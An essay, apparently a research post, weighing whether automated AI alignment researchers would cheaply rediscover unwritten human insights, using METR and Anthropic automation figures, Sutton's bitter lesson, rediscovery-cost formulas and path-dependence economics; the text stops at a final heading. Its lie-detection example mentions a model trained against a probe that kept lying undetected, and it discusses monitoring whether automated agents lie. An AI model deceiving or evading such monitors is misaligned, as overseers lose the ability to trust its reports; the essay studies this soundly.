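# Would automated AI researchers cheaply rediscover alignment insights that humans never wrote down?

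## What goes unwritten, and why automation raises the question

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Its written record consists of papers, blog posts, code and talks. Alignment researchers also know a good deal that they haven't recorded, including which approaches they tried and dropped, which settings make an experiment work, and how they came to frame a problem as they did. Until recently this mattered mainly to new colleagues, who could ask. AI companies have now begun to hand research to AI agents, which work from the written record and whatever their operators tell them. These agents may rediscover the unwritten insights quickly and cheaply. If they won't, people should probably write the insights down before handing over more of the research.

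Suppose a researcher has spent a year on lie detection in language models. She trains probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether it is lying. She has published nothing, but she has a folder of notes on about sixty experiments, most of which failed, along with plots and half-page attempts to work out what "lying" should mean for a language model. Turning the folder into something a stranger could use would take two months, which she could instead spend on her next set of experiments. She should run the experiments if AI agents will soon be able to find in a weekend whatever the folder holds, but if they won't, the write-up may be the most useful thing she does all year.

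### Automated alignment researchers in late 2026

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human input. Much of the public evidence on how close current models come to this is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest results for public models in November. METR's original plot had shown that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot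 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, had predicted much the same order in March: well-specified technical work first, then open-ended work within a domain, then turning vague concerns into precise questions, and finally deciding which directions are worth pursuing. Africa put the best models' time horizon at about 14.5 hours at that point, but noted one view that this was an overestimate.

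In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to do most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the tasks measured. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, had Claude study how much of each task AI did, and had a separate Claude model assign the rating. The estimate calls for some caution because the company's own models graded their own share of the work. It also covers all AI research, of which safety is a small part. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of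 work*, a Reuters story, puts safety's share of research computing power at about 6% in a sample week in July, or 12% for the research that AI carried out itself.

### Four kinds of undocumented insight

An undocumented insight is something a human researcher learned that appears neither in an AI system's training data nor in any text the system can read. The researcher's folder contains four kinds, and there is little reason to expect all four to be equally easy for an AI system to rediscover.

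One is the positive result: a method that works, or a claim that turns out to be true. In her case, a probe that she trained on lies about geography also catches lies about medicine. A real example appears in *2018 update our new research directions*, a strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that at the time worked mostly on the theory of alignment. Nate Soares (2018) mentions in passing that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how a reasoning system can justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. He promised a paper in a footnote, "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he was not putting much time into papers. Positive results tend to come with a test. An agent that happens to train the same probe gets a high accuracy score, which is enough to show that it has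 found something. Rediscovering such a result mostly takes trying things until one works.

A dead end is an approach that someone tried and abandoned, together with the reason it failed. The researcher once trained her model to lower the probe's lie score, and the model kept lying in a way the probe missed. Soares writes that MIRI, which was then researching new foundations for optimisation, knew of many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to look for them, but he doesn't name any. Agents that lack a record of a dead end may each repeat the failure separately. That matters little when a failed run costs a few dollars. But failures are hard to interpret. The idea may have been bad or the code may have had a bug, and a bare "didn't work" in a notebook doesn't show which. An approach that failed on a 2024 model may also work on a 2026 one, so a careless note could discourage agents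 from trying something they should.

Practical know-how is the knowledge needed to make a method work at all. The researcher has learned that her probe is reliable only at the last word of an answer, and that a labelling bug produced half of her early successes. Africa gives a second-hand example from Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The work went slowly despite a strong team and access to automation, partly because of problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose members were too correlated. Ten judges who make the same mistakes are little better than one. An agent that runs the same experiment will encounter most of these obstacles by itself, and may overcome them in minutes. The labelling bug is harder to notice because it produces good-looking numbers and no error message.

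A framing is a way of posing a problem that determines what counts as a solution and which methods get tried. Halfway through her year, the researcher switched from asking whether the model's statement was false to asking whether the model would have answered differently if it had expected someone to check. That changed her datasets, her metric and her opinion of her earlier results. Africa describes a case where the framing is still unsettled. People who study a model's "persona", roughly the character it presents, could formalise it as a dynamical attractor (a state the model drifts back to), a latent factor (a hidden variable behind many behaviours), a cluster in the space of its activations, or something else. Each choice leads to different experiments, and a good score on those experiments does not show that the chosen formalisation captured what people were worried about.

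So a framing can be missing without anything visibly going wrong. Rediscovery cost is the compute, money and calendar time it takes to find an insight again without a record of it, and it has to include whatever is spent on recognising the insight. Recognition takes close to nothing for the probe result but could be most of the total for a framing.

### How much stays unwritten

There is no inventory of what alignment researchers have not written down, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one, so the available evidence is testimony. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment theorist, once said in an online discussion that there was a "big gap" between what he had written up and what he would like to write up. His examples included his reasons for keeping alignment techniques separate from decisions about whose values an AI should serve, and his updated views on how models generalise.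 He also described other people's unwritten ideas. He thought experimentally minded researchers shared a coherent set of intuitions about what humans can verify and how far an ad hoc approach to alignment can go, but he knew of no good write-up. He said people around MIRI had hard-to-articulate views on why machine learning is likely to produce systems that choose actions for their consequences.

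Nearly everything Christiano listed is a framing or an argument, and none of his examples is an experiment. He apologised that none of the ideas was really crisp, which is probably partly why they had not been written down.

MIRI went further and made silence the default. Under the policy that Soares announced in 2018, most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made an explicit decision to release them. Some of the reasons concerned danger: an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers who worried about this reported that they thought more freely behind closed doors. Other reasons concerned effort, and they are close to the choice facing the researcher with the folder. MIRI believed it would reach the critical insights faster by staying on new research than by explaining old research. Soares compared its current ideas to the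 journals of Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the journals and wait for the equations. (Maxwell, though, got there by reading Faraday, and so the comparison cuts both ways.)

Soares also complained that AI had no venue for papers that mainly report that their authors used to be confused about something and are now less so. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as a result. This is a reason to expect framings in particular to go unpublished, at MIRI or anywhere else. He also listed duplicated effort as a drawback of the policy, since other researchers (in 2018, human ones) might independently find a withheld result.

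Commercial secrecy now also keeps knowledge out of the public record. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help competing developers. The assessment covered AI research in general, so it is weak evidence of how much alignment work Anthropic holds back. But it does show that outside readers, human or AI, can lack most of what a lab knows about a question even when the lab has invited evaluators in.

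### Three ways a record reaches an AI researcher

Anthropic's own agents may well be able to read what Anthropic redacted, so whether an insight counts as undocumented depends on which AI system is doing the research and how it gets access to text.

Text can reach a language model through its training data, though the model absorbs only some of it. This route favours public material that predates the training run and that many people have repeated. A blog post with forty readers may have almost no effect on the model, even if the developer included it.

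While it works, an agent can also search the web, open papers, and read any code, documents and experiment logs its operator has connected. Rough notes are good enough, because the agent can read them directly and does not need to have learned their contents beforehand. But an agent that does not suspect a labelling bug has no particular reason to search for one. By Africa's account, Anthropic named insufficient context as one of the main remaining obstacles to automating its own work, and set up shared documents and tooling in response.

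The remaining route is instruction from a human. Whoever writes the prompt for a task can include anything they know, such as the goal, the constraints and what the team has already tried. Prompts also pass on framings more than people may realise, since whoever sets a task has already chosen a way of posing it. The researcher with the folder could pass on a lot this way, but only to agents she prompts herself.

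"Undocumented" means absent from all three, which is stricter than "unpublished". Anyone who reports that an AI rediscovered an unwritten insight therefore has to rule out each of the routes. A paper that leaves out dead ends may still hint at them, and so may a prompt from someone who remembers them.

### The two positions

The researcher has limited time to decide, though forecasts of how much differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely on benchmark tasks that are tidier than real work. He finds that, at an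 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models handle in practice, according to OpenAI's internal data. The ratio for Google is 41.

Some people think she should leave the folder alone. They expect AI researchers to be fast, cheap and numerous, and to relearn whatever a person learned in a year of experiments in much less time, along with things the person missed. They often cite the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. On this view, a write-up would take time away from new work.

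The opposing view is that she should write her insights down soon. Automated researchers start from the written record, which shapes the problems they choose and the methods they try, and early choices can keep influencing a field after better options exist. On this view, an insight that is missing when automation begins may stay missing for a long time, however much computing power the agents have.

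## The argument that rediscovery will be cheap

Those who would leave the folder alone seldom spell out their reasoning. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI research labour will soon be fast and plentiful.
2. An insight that one human researcher found is within reach of AI researchers who make enough tries.
3. So the rediscovery cost of that insight falls towards zero.
4. So a write-up saves almost nothing, and the researcher should spend the time on new work.

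The claim about labour is fairly widespread. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* starts from the observation that human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems at the level of top human experts could therefore do at least as well as human labour alone, and much faster. On the claim about reach, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as a human can too. There is also some direct support from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers' best method for reducing measurable failures, such as deception, beat ideas from experienced human researchers. But Leike's argument covers only whether automated researchers can find an insight, not how much effort that would take.

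### Research as a single sum

The argument often relies on what Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel calls the additive model in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In this model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, humans do some of it, AI does more, and things go well if the total is large enough. If AI will do a thousand times as much as humans, one more or one less year of human work hardly matters.

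Gietelink Oldenziel describes the model without endorsing it. He attributes it to people who say that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI does much of the research, and he suspects that some of them just lack ideas. He finds a similar assumption among advocates of a pause in AI development. Most of them admit that a pause can't last forever, so unless they expect a very long one, they must be counting on faster research later. He instead proposes a multiplicative model, in which human understanding multiplies what AI researchers achieve. A commenter on his post accepts the idea of crunch time but doubts that all research is interchangeable, and would have people work now on two kinds of problems: those that AI will be slow to speed up, such as very conceptual ones, and those that a few years of hard work could turn into problems AI can speed up.

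Kim writes in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* that a year of today's alignment progress may later take a day. At that rate, automated researchers would redo the whole folder in a day, and the researcher would have spent two months writing to save them that day. Kim's estimate applies only if the automated research loop turns out to be much more powerful than the present one. It also excludes the creation of benchmarks, which seems to require deep understanding and may not be easy to automate. The estimate is of calendar time, so a day of research could still be expensive if it took ten thousand agents.

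### What Sutton claimed

The argument's historical support comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods relying on computation win by a wide margin. His explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within little more than the length of a typical project. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

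He gives four examples. In chess, a program relying on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s, and deep learning later reduced the role of human knowledge further. Computer vision programs once looked for edges or hand-designed features. Modern neural networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same filter across a whole image, and a few invariances.

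Sutton sees the same pattern in these histories. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they do in practice, because they compete for researchers' time and because human knowledge complicates methods in ways that make them worse at using computation. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

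### From built-in knowledge to write-ups

The same reasoning can be applied to the folder, with the alignment researcher in place of the chess programmer and an AAR in place of the chess program. Her note that the probe works only at the last word of an answer resembles a programmer's rule of thumb about pawns. It helps this year but becomes pointless once agents can test the probe at every word. The two months of writing also take time away from running new experiments or building better automated researchers.

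But an AI agent can discard a written note, whereas a program can't discard a rule of thumb built into it. A rule in a chess program's evaluation function affects every move, and a vision system that begins by extracting edges can't use whatever the edge detector removed. An agent treats a write-up as data, so it can test the note about the last word with one small experiment and drop it if it fails. Its general method of running experiments and learning from the results doesn't change. Built-in rules that the system couldn't discard caused most of the harm in Sutton's examples, and that problem is largely absent here.

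ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* also interprets Sutton's essay as being about the knowledge of people who build machine-learning systems, which leaves a "giant loophole" for the human-made text that the systems train on. The post faults the analogy with chess and Go, because a program can generate unlimited games of the same quality, whereas people have to write the text. Alignment experiments fall somewhere in between. An agent can produce its own results by running them, so it doesn't depend on the folder as a language model depends on human text. But each run costs money, and there are no rules like those of a game to determine whether it succeeded.

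Sutton's later remarks add little support for the argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to supersede them. He saw nothing wrong in principle with starting from human knowledge, but he thought people get locked into it. He also accepted knowledge that people supply, as long as the system has a definition of success to check it against. And he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. At MIT in May 2026, he imagined future textbooks that allow for building in "some good domain knowledge" while giving the larger role to open-ended learning, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

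Sutton's worry about lock-in applies if agents treat a folder as instructions instead of evidence. Otherwise, the essay supports only the claim that agents with enough computation will eventually be able to do without the folder, which is weaker than what the argument requires. Sutton says that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so the folder would still help if automated researchers have only a year or two to do the alignment work that matters.

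Trask makes the opposite case in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, but that argument also proves too little. Trask estimates that relearning from scratch everything that evolution and human culture have learned could take more than 10^50 operations, compared with about 10^26 for current AI models. Nobody proposes that an AI alignment researcher do this. It would start with whatever its training data contained, and writing down the missing insights would add only a little to that. The dispute is over how hard those insights would be to rediscover, which depends on what they are.

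### Go as the favourable case

Go shows how little time and human input rediscovery can take when conditions suit it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program called AlphaGo Zero that was given only the rules and trained from random play. In about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it found the standard corner sequences of professional players, along with human concepts of opening play, tactics and endgame. It later preferred corner sequences that nobody had known. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, described this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a successor program, AlphaZero, independently found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings.

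To test how much human games helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It started out stronger, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then won 89 of 100 games against a program that used human games and hand-made features.

Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. How easily people learn something is therefore a poor guide to how early a machine will learn it. Go is also about as favourable to rediscovery as a domain gets, because the rules defined the problem, the final score determined the winner without error, and the program could play millions of games.

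### What rediscovery costs

A simple formula shows how far alignment research can depart from that case. Suppose each try at finding an insight costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries, and that the agent recognises success when it comes. Let n be the expected number of tries. The agent always makes one, and with probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, so n = 1 + (1 − p)n. That gives n = 1/p, and an expected rediscovery cost of c/p. If writing the insight up costs w, and reading and checking the write-up costs r, then the write-up is worth

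V = c/p − w − r.

In an invented example for the researcher's folder, a try costs $50, her two months of writing cost $30,000, and an agent's reading and checking cost $100.

| Chance of success per try | Expected tries | Rediscovery cost | Value of the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $500 | −$29,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $5,000 | −$25,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $19,900 |
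| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $469,900 |

The write-up breaks even when about one try in 600 succeeds. If a try cost $5, the threshold would move to about one in 6,000. If she spent only $500 worth of time tidying her rough notes, the threshold would be one in 12 at the original price per try. Cheaper agents therefore help the argument, but p, the chance that a try succeeds, can vary by many orders of magnitude from one insight to the next. If p is low enough, rediscovery will cost more than the write-up after almost any fall in price.

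Recent systems give a rough idea of p for results that people have published. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of three machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and disabled web access. Their system recovered 62.7% of the individual findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a simpler multi-agent system with a comparable budget for experiments. In February, the best agents that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested in *FIRE-Bench* had scored below 50 out of 100 on a similar task. These average rates are high, but the agents still missed some findings. In a study of whether a game-playing network makes plans, for example, Du and Chung's agents usually identified the right internal representations but failed to discover that the network plans both forwards and backwards.

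The average success rate understates how many tries rediscovery takes, because hard insights take most of the tries. Suppose agents find half of the insights in one of every two tries and the other half in one of every thousand. The average success rate is about 25%, which suggests four tries per insight. The true average is 501, since the easy insights take two tries and the hard ones take a thousand. Iyengar (2026) measured a milder version of this effect on school-competition mathematics in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. A small language model solved the average problem 27% of the time, so ten tries should have solved 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The measured rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to get stuck on the same ones, so adding a different agent may not help much.

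The cost of finding a whole field's insights can grow faster than the number of insights. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models discovery as a loop in which an AI system generates candidates, checks them and learns from the accepted ones. If the rarity of findings follows a particular long-tailed pattern, the cost of making D discoveries grows as D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, doubling the number of discoveries quadruples the cost. This result is a theorem about an idealised loop, and nobody has measured α for alignment research.

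The formula also assumes that one rediscovery is enough. If m separate groups need the insight and don't share it, writing it down saves m times c/p, and she only has to write it down once. This matters particularly for dead ends. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 24,008 agent runs and found that 90.2% of the money went to runs that fell short of a reference score. It counts this spending as useful exploration that is wasted only if later agents lack the record and repeat the work.

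### Many tries at once

Automated researchers can work in parallel, which is much of what people mean when they call AI labour fast. Suppose each try takes a week and has a one in 100 chance of success. A single agent would need 100 weeks on average to succeed. With a hundred agents, the chance of at least one success in the first week is 63%, and the average time to the first success is about eleven days.

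The total cost rises, however. The hundred agents make 158 tries on average instead of 100, because the others finish their week even if one has already succeeded. At $50 a try, that comes to about $7,900 instead of $5,000. Parallel work also saves no time where each step has to wait for the one before. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* puts most theoretical alignment work in this group, including work on understanding intelligence.

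### When success is hard to recognise

So far the agent could always tell whether a result was correct. Suppose instead that it relies on an imperfect check, which passes 90% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. With p still at one in 100, a thousand tries yield ten correct results, of which nine pass, and 990 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass. Only about 15% of the results that pass are correct.

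More tries do not raise that figure. Iyengar derives the exact formula, in which a is the chance that a try is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system submits one accepted result at random after N tries, the probability that it submits a correct result is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). As N grows, this levels off at a/s, which is 15% in the example. Iyengar's mathematics data show a similar gap. With enough samples, the small model produced a correct answer at least once for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote over its answers was right on only about 43%. Extra judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one test set, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

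Someone can of course examine each accepted result properly. If that costs v, the expected rediscovery cost becomes

(c + sv)/a.

If each examination costs $2,000, roughly a few days of a researcher's time, the insight that cost $5,000 in the table costs about $18,600. About $13,000 of that pays for examining results, most of them wrong, and this cost would remain even if the tries were free. Plentiful labour therefore doesn't bring the cost of rediscovery near zero unless checking becomes cheap too.

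The problem gets worse as the search moves on to harder insights. Correct results become rarer, but the check still passes wrong ones at the same rate, so Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that invalid findings can eventually accumulate faster than genuine ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same tendency in code that had to pass unit tests. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns, because a few attempts had solved the easy tasks and false passes were more likely on the rest. For a fuzzy task, a proper examination may not exist.

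### Where the argument holds

Rediscovering an insight takes very little work when it answers a question somebody has already posed, an easy and reliable test can confirm it, and nobody needs it before the search is likely to finish. The note about the last word of an answer easily meets all three conditions. Any agent that trains a lie-detection probe has to choose where to read it, and it can find the best place in an afternoon by comparing accuracy on fresh data.

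The word "try" implies that the question is already known, which is easy to miss. If only a fraction q of the agents' tries address the right question, the expected cost is c/(qp), and q may be close to zero for a framing that nobody has thought of. More capable agents won't necessarily fix this soon. In Africa's moderate forecast, people can fully delegate open-ended empirical work in machine learning by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle.

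Time can matter more than money. Suppose that p is one in 1,000 and that a hundred agents, each taking a week per try, have five weeks before somebody needs the answer. They can make 500 tries, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^500, or about 61%. A write-up would remove that 61% chance of not having the answer in time, which could be worth far more than the $50,000 it saves in tries. Carlsmith warns that the broad automation of science might come so late in a rapid takeoff of AI capabilities that much of the time needed for alignment research has already gone. Whoever puts the first automated alignment researchers to work will need some of what is in the researcher's folder even earlier, because they will want to know whether those agents are lying and can't wait for the same agents to rediscover how to tell.

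## The argument that the written record steers the search

Lack of time is also where the opposing argument starts. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, alignment research that would take people decades looks pointless. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replied that AI researchers could continue such work, and that what people leave behind will affect what those researchers do. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

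1. The directions that people can hand to AI researchers are the legible ones, meaning those that someone has made clear enough to put in a prompt.
2. Any research that people do beforehand changes the mix of legible directions, even if it gets nowhere near a practical result.
3. A capable AI can start from a hopelessly incomplete agenda. Without one, people have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.
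4. People also direct AI researchers better, and choose better between directions, when they already understand those directions fairly well.
5. So partial progress before the handover is valuable, whether or not people could ever have finished the work.

Nesov applies this argument mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. Work on interpretability or on controlling untrusted AI systems is more likely to be useful soon, so the case for doing it depends less on this argument.

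The post is about doing new research, but its argument also applies to the researcher's folder. She has already made partial progress but hasn't made it legible to others. This hardly matters for the note about reading the probe at the last word, because the AI's own judgement is enough there. It matters more for her question about whether the model would have answered differently if it had expected a check. If nobody writes that question down, it is left to the agents whether they ask it.

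Nesov limits the claim to a critical period, which lasts while people still effectively control the AI systems, or while roughly aligned systems are in charge and really are trying to help with alignment. During this period, outcomes are path-dependent, and the current research culture shapes them. The period ends when superintelligent systems become reflectively stable, which roughly means that they would keep their values and ways of reasoning after examining them. From then on, their development no longer depends on the path that led there. Nesov can therefore accept that AI would eventually find everything in the folder. The disagreement is about the critical period, when AI researchers may be settling what their successors will value.

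### Replies to Nesov

Nikola Jurkovic objected that somebody has to decide to assign agents to a direction, probably the leadership of an AI company. If so, researchers should work on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their research would help, because the agents will probably never pursue a direction that the leaders don't respect. John Wentworth answered that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders can run their own agendas, as they already do, if just one company sells access to its best models. Lucas Teixeira pointed out that companies control most of the computing power and may keep it for their own research once that research is automated. Thane Ruthenis added that they may stop selling their strongest models, for instance because of what the models could do in cyberwarfare, and that during rapid progress even a 90-day lag could mean a huge gap in capability.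 Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research much. Who decides matters less for a public write-up than for an unfinished research programme, because any agent that searches the literature can find the write-up, though the researcher can't assume that anyone will act on it.

Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He gave three reasons, and nobody answered them under Nesov's post. The first is that half a paper on decision theory is better for a future AI than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone to monitoring existing systems or to governance. This is a stronger objection to years of new theory than to two months of writing or $500 worth of tidying up notes. It still applies to the folder, because the experiments the researcher would otherwise run are also about detecting lies in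 current models.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that current agendas may be flawed, in which case giving them to AI systems would entrench bad ideas. It might be better to give the systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) formally models how such entrenchment could happen. In the model, N agents form beliefs partly by trusting one another, λ₁ measures how much people trust AI systems, and λ₂ measures how much AI systems trust people. The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above or below 1. In simulations, the group's beliefs converged towards the truth when this value was 0.9, but converged on something false in all 15 runs when it was 1.1. With 101 agents and equal trust in both directions, the threshold is a trust of only 0.1, and it falls as more agents join.

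The worry about entrenchment depends on the record steering AI researchers, so it is an argument about what to write. In the model, deference causes the entrenchment. A folder of mostly failed experiments, with the reasons they failed, gives agents grounds to doubt an agenda that would look better than it is if they saw only the published successes.

The remaining objection was that the argument may be motivated reasoning, since theorists want a reason to carry on with theory. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't identify a flaw in it. A researcher who would rather run experiments than spend two months writing likewise has a motive to believe that nobody needs the write-up.

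The commenter Mis-Understandings noted that Nesov's strategy works only if the approaches that are fruitful for people are also fruitful for AI. The commenter thought it would be most useful to hand over a way to verify an approach and information about whether it would ultimately work. If an agenda includes neither, an agent can use it to choose a starting point but not to decide when to stop.

### Human understanding as a multiplier

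Gietelink Oldenziel's multiplicative model, proposed in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, gives another reason to think that early human work keeps its value. In this model, human experts become more like research managers with AI graduate students, and progress depends on how well they direct and judge the students' work. Suppose people have 10 units of understanding and AI researchers will supply 1,000 units of labour. If the two add up, one more unit of understanding raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, or about 0.1%. If they multiply, it raises the total from 10,000 to 11,000, or 10%, and the gain would still be 10% with a thousand times more AI labour.

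In this model, the managers' own understanding is multiplied, so it doesn't directly follow that anyone should write things down. One commenter asked whether this meant current safety research is mostly a way of training researchers. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the training and the knowledge both seemed significant. The researcher with the folder is already trained, and a write-up would pass some of her training on to other people who manage agents.

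Another commenter accepted that supervision would be the bottleneck, but expected work on scalable oversight to help more with any given problem than studying that problem directly. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, formal verification and debate. The commenter argued that better oversight would let people deploy stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe, that a shortage of expert supervisors wouldn't last long, and that the benefits would extend to other people's problems too.

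The counter-reply was that "the same risk" means little when experts put the chance of doom anywhere from 99% to 0.0001%, and that measuring the risk properly would take the kind of basic research that oversight was supposed to replace. The commenter answered that the relevant risk is that of a particular model in a particular deployment, on which experts should differ much less, and that a safety team would only need to be equally worried about two plans. That seems a workable standard for deciding which model to use, but it doesn't help anyone choose which question the model should work on, which is what Nesov's argument is about. Her folder falls under both headings, because a working lie detector is an oversight tool.

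### Path dependence in economics

Nesov borrows the idea of path dependence from economics. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of the people prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. People get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead changes at random. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is the better choice for everybody, so nobody picks the other again. Which one wins depends on who happened to arrive early. Arthur also worked out the opposite case, in which technologies become less attractive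 as they spread. In that case the effects of arrival order average out, and each technology ends up with half of the market.

A second example, which Puffert takes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), is closer to research. Technology A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. After 90 adoptions B's payoff would be 31 and A's only 19. But B is never adopted, because the first person does better with A and so does everyone after that, even though no one misjudges their own payoff. A new framing is often in B's position, since its first experiments look crude next to the hundredth paper on an established method.

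The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs avoided the jamming problem. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers happened to use QWERTY. David gives three conditions for the lock-in that followed. Typists' skills had to match their machines, each new typist or machine made the layout more attractive to the next buyer, and typists could not cheaply relearn. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although the technical reason for it was disappearing.

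Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Puffert, who has defended the importance of path dependence, concedes that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious and that retraining typists would not be worth the cost. The remaining estimates of Dvorak's advantage range from 2% to about 10%. But Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's account of how QWERTY won, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame David's article for entrenching two misconceptions. The keyboard is at most weak evidence that path dependence does harm.

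Puffert gives better examples. British railways kept using small coal wagons until after the Second World War, although by one estimate modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Civilian nuclear power adopted a reactor design from submarines because governments were in a hurry during the Cold War. Engineers then learned so much about that design that it remained the sensible choice, even though other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. The reactor case is the closest to alignment research, because the design's advantage came from accumulated knowledge.

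Liebowitz and Margolis also argued, in later work that Puffert discusses, that bad outcomes shouldn't last if people can foresee them and coordinate. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost until B caught up. AI researchers should find coordination easy. A company with ten thousand agents can assign five hundred of them to an unpopular direction, and an agent needs only a new prompt to change direction, whereas a typist had to retrain. Foresight is harder, because nobody knows how useful a framing will be before someone develops it. David's second condition clearly applies to research, where every paper adds to the text, code and benchmarks that the next agent starts from.

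### Choosing directions in proportion to past papers

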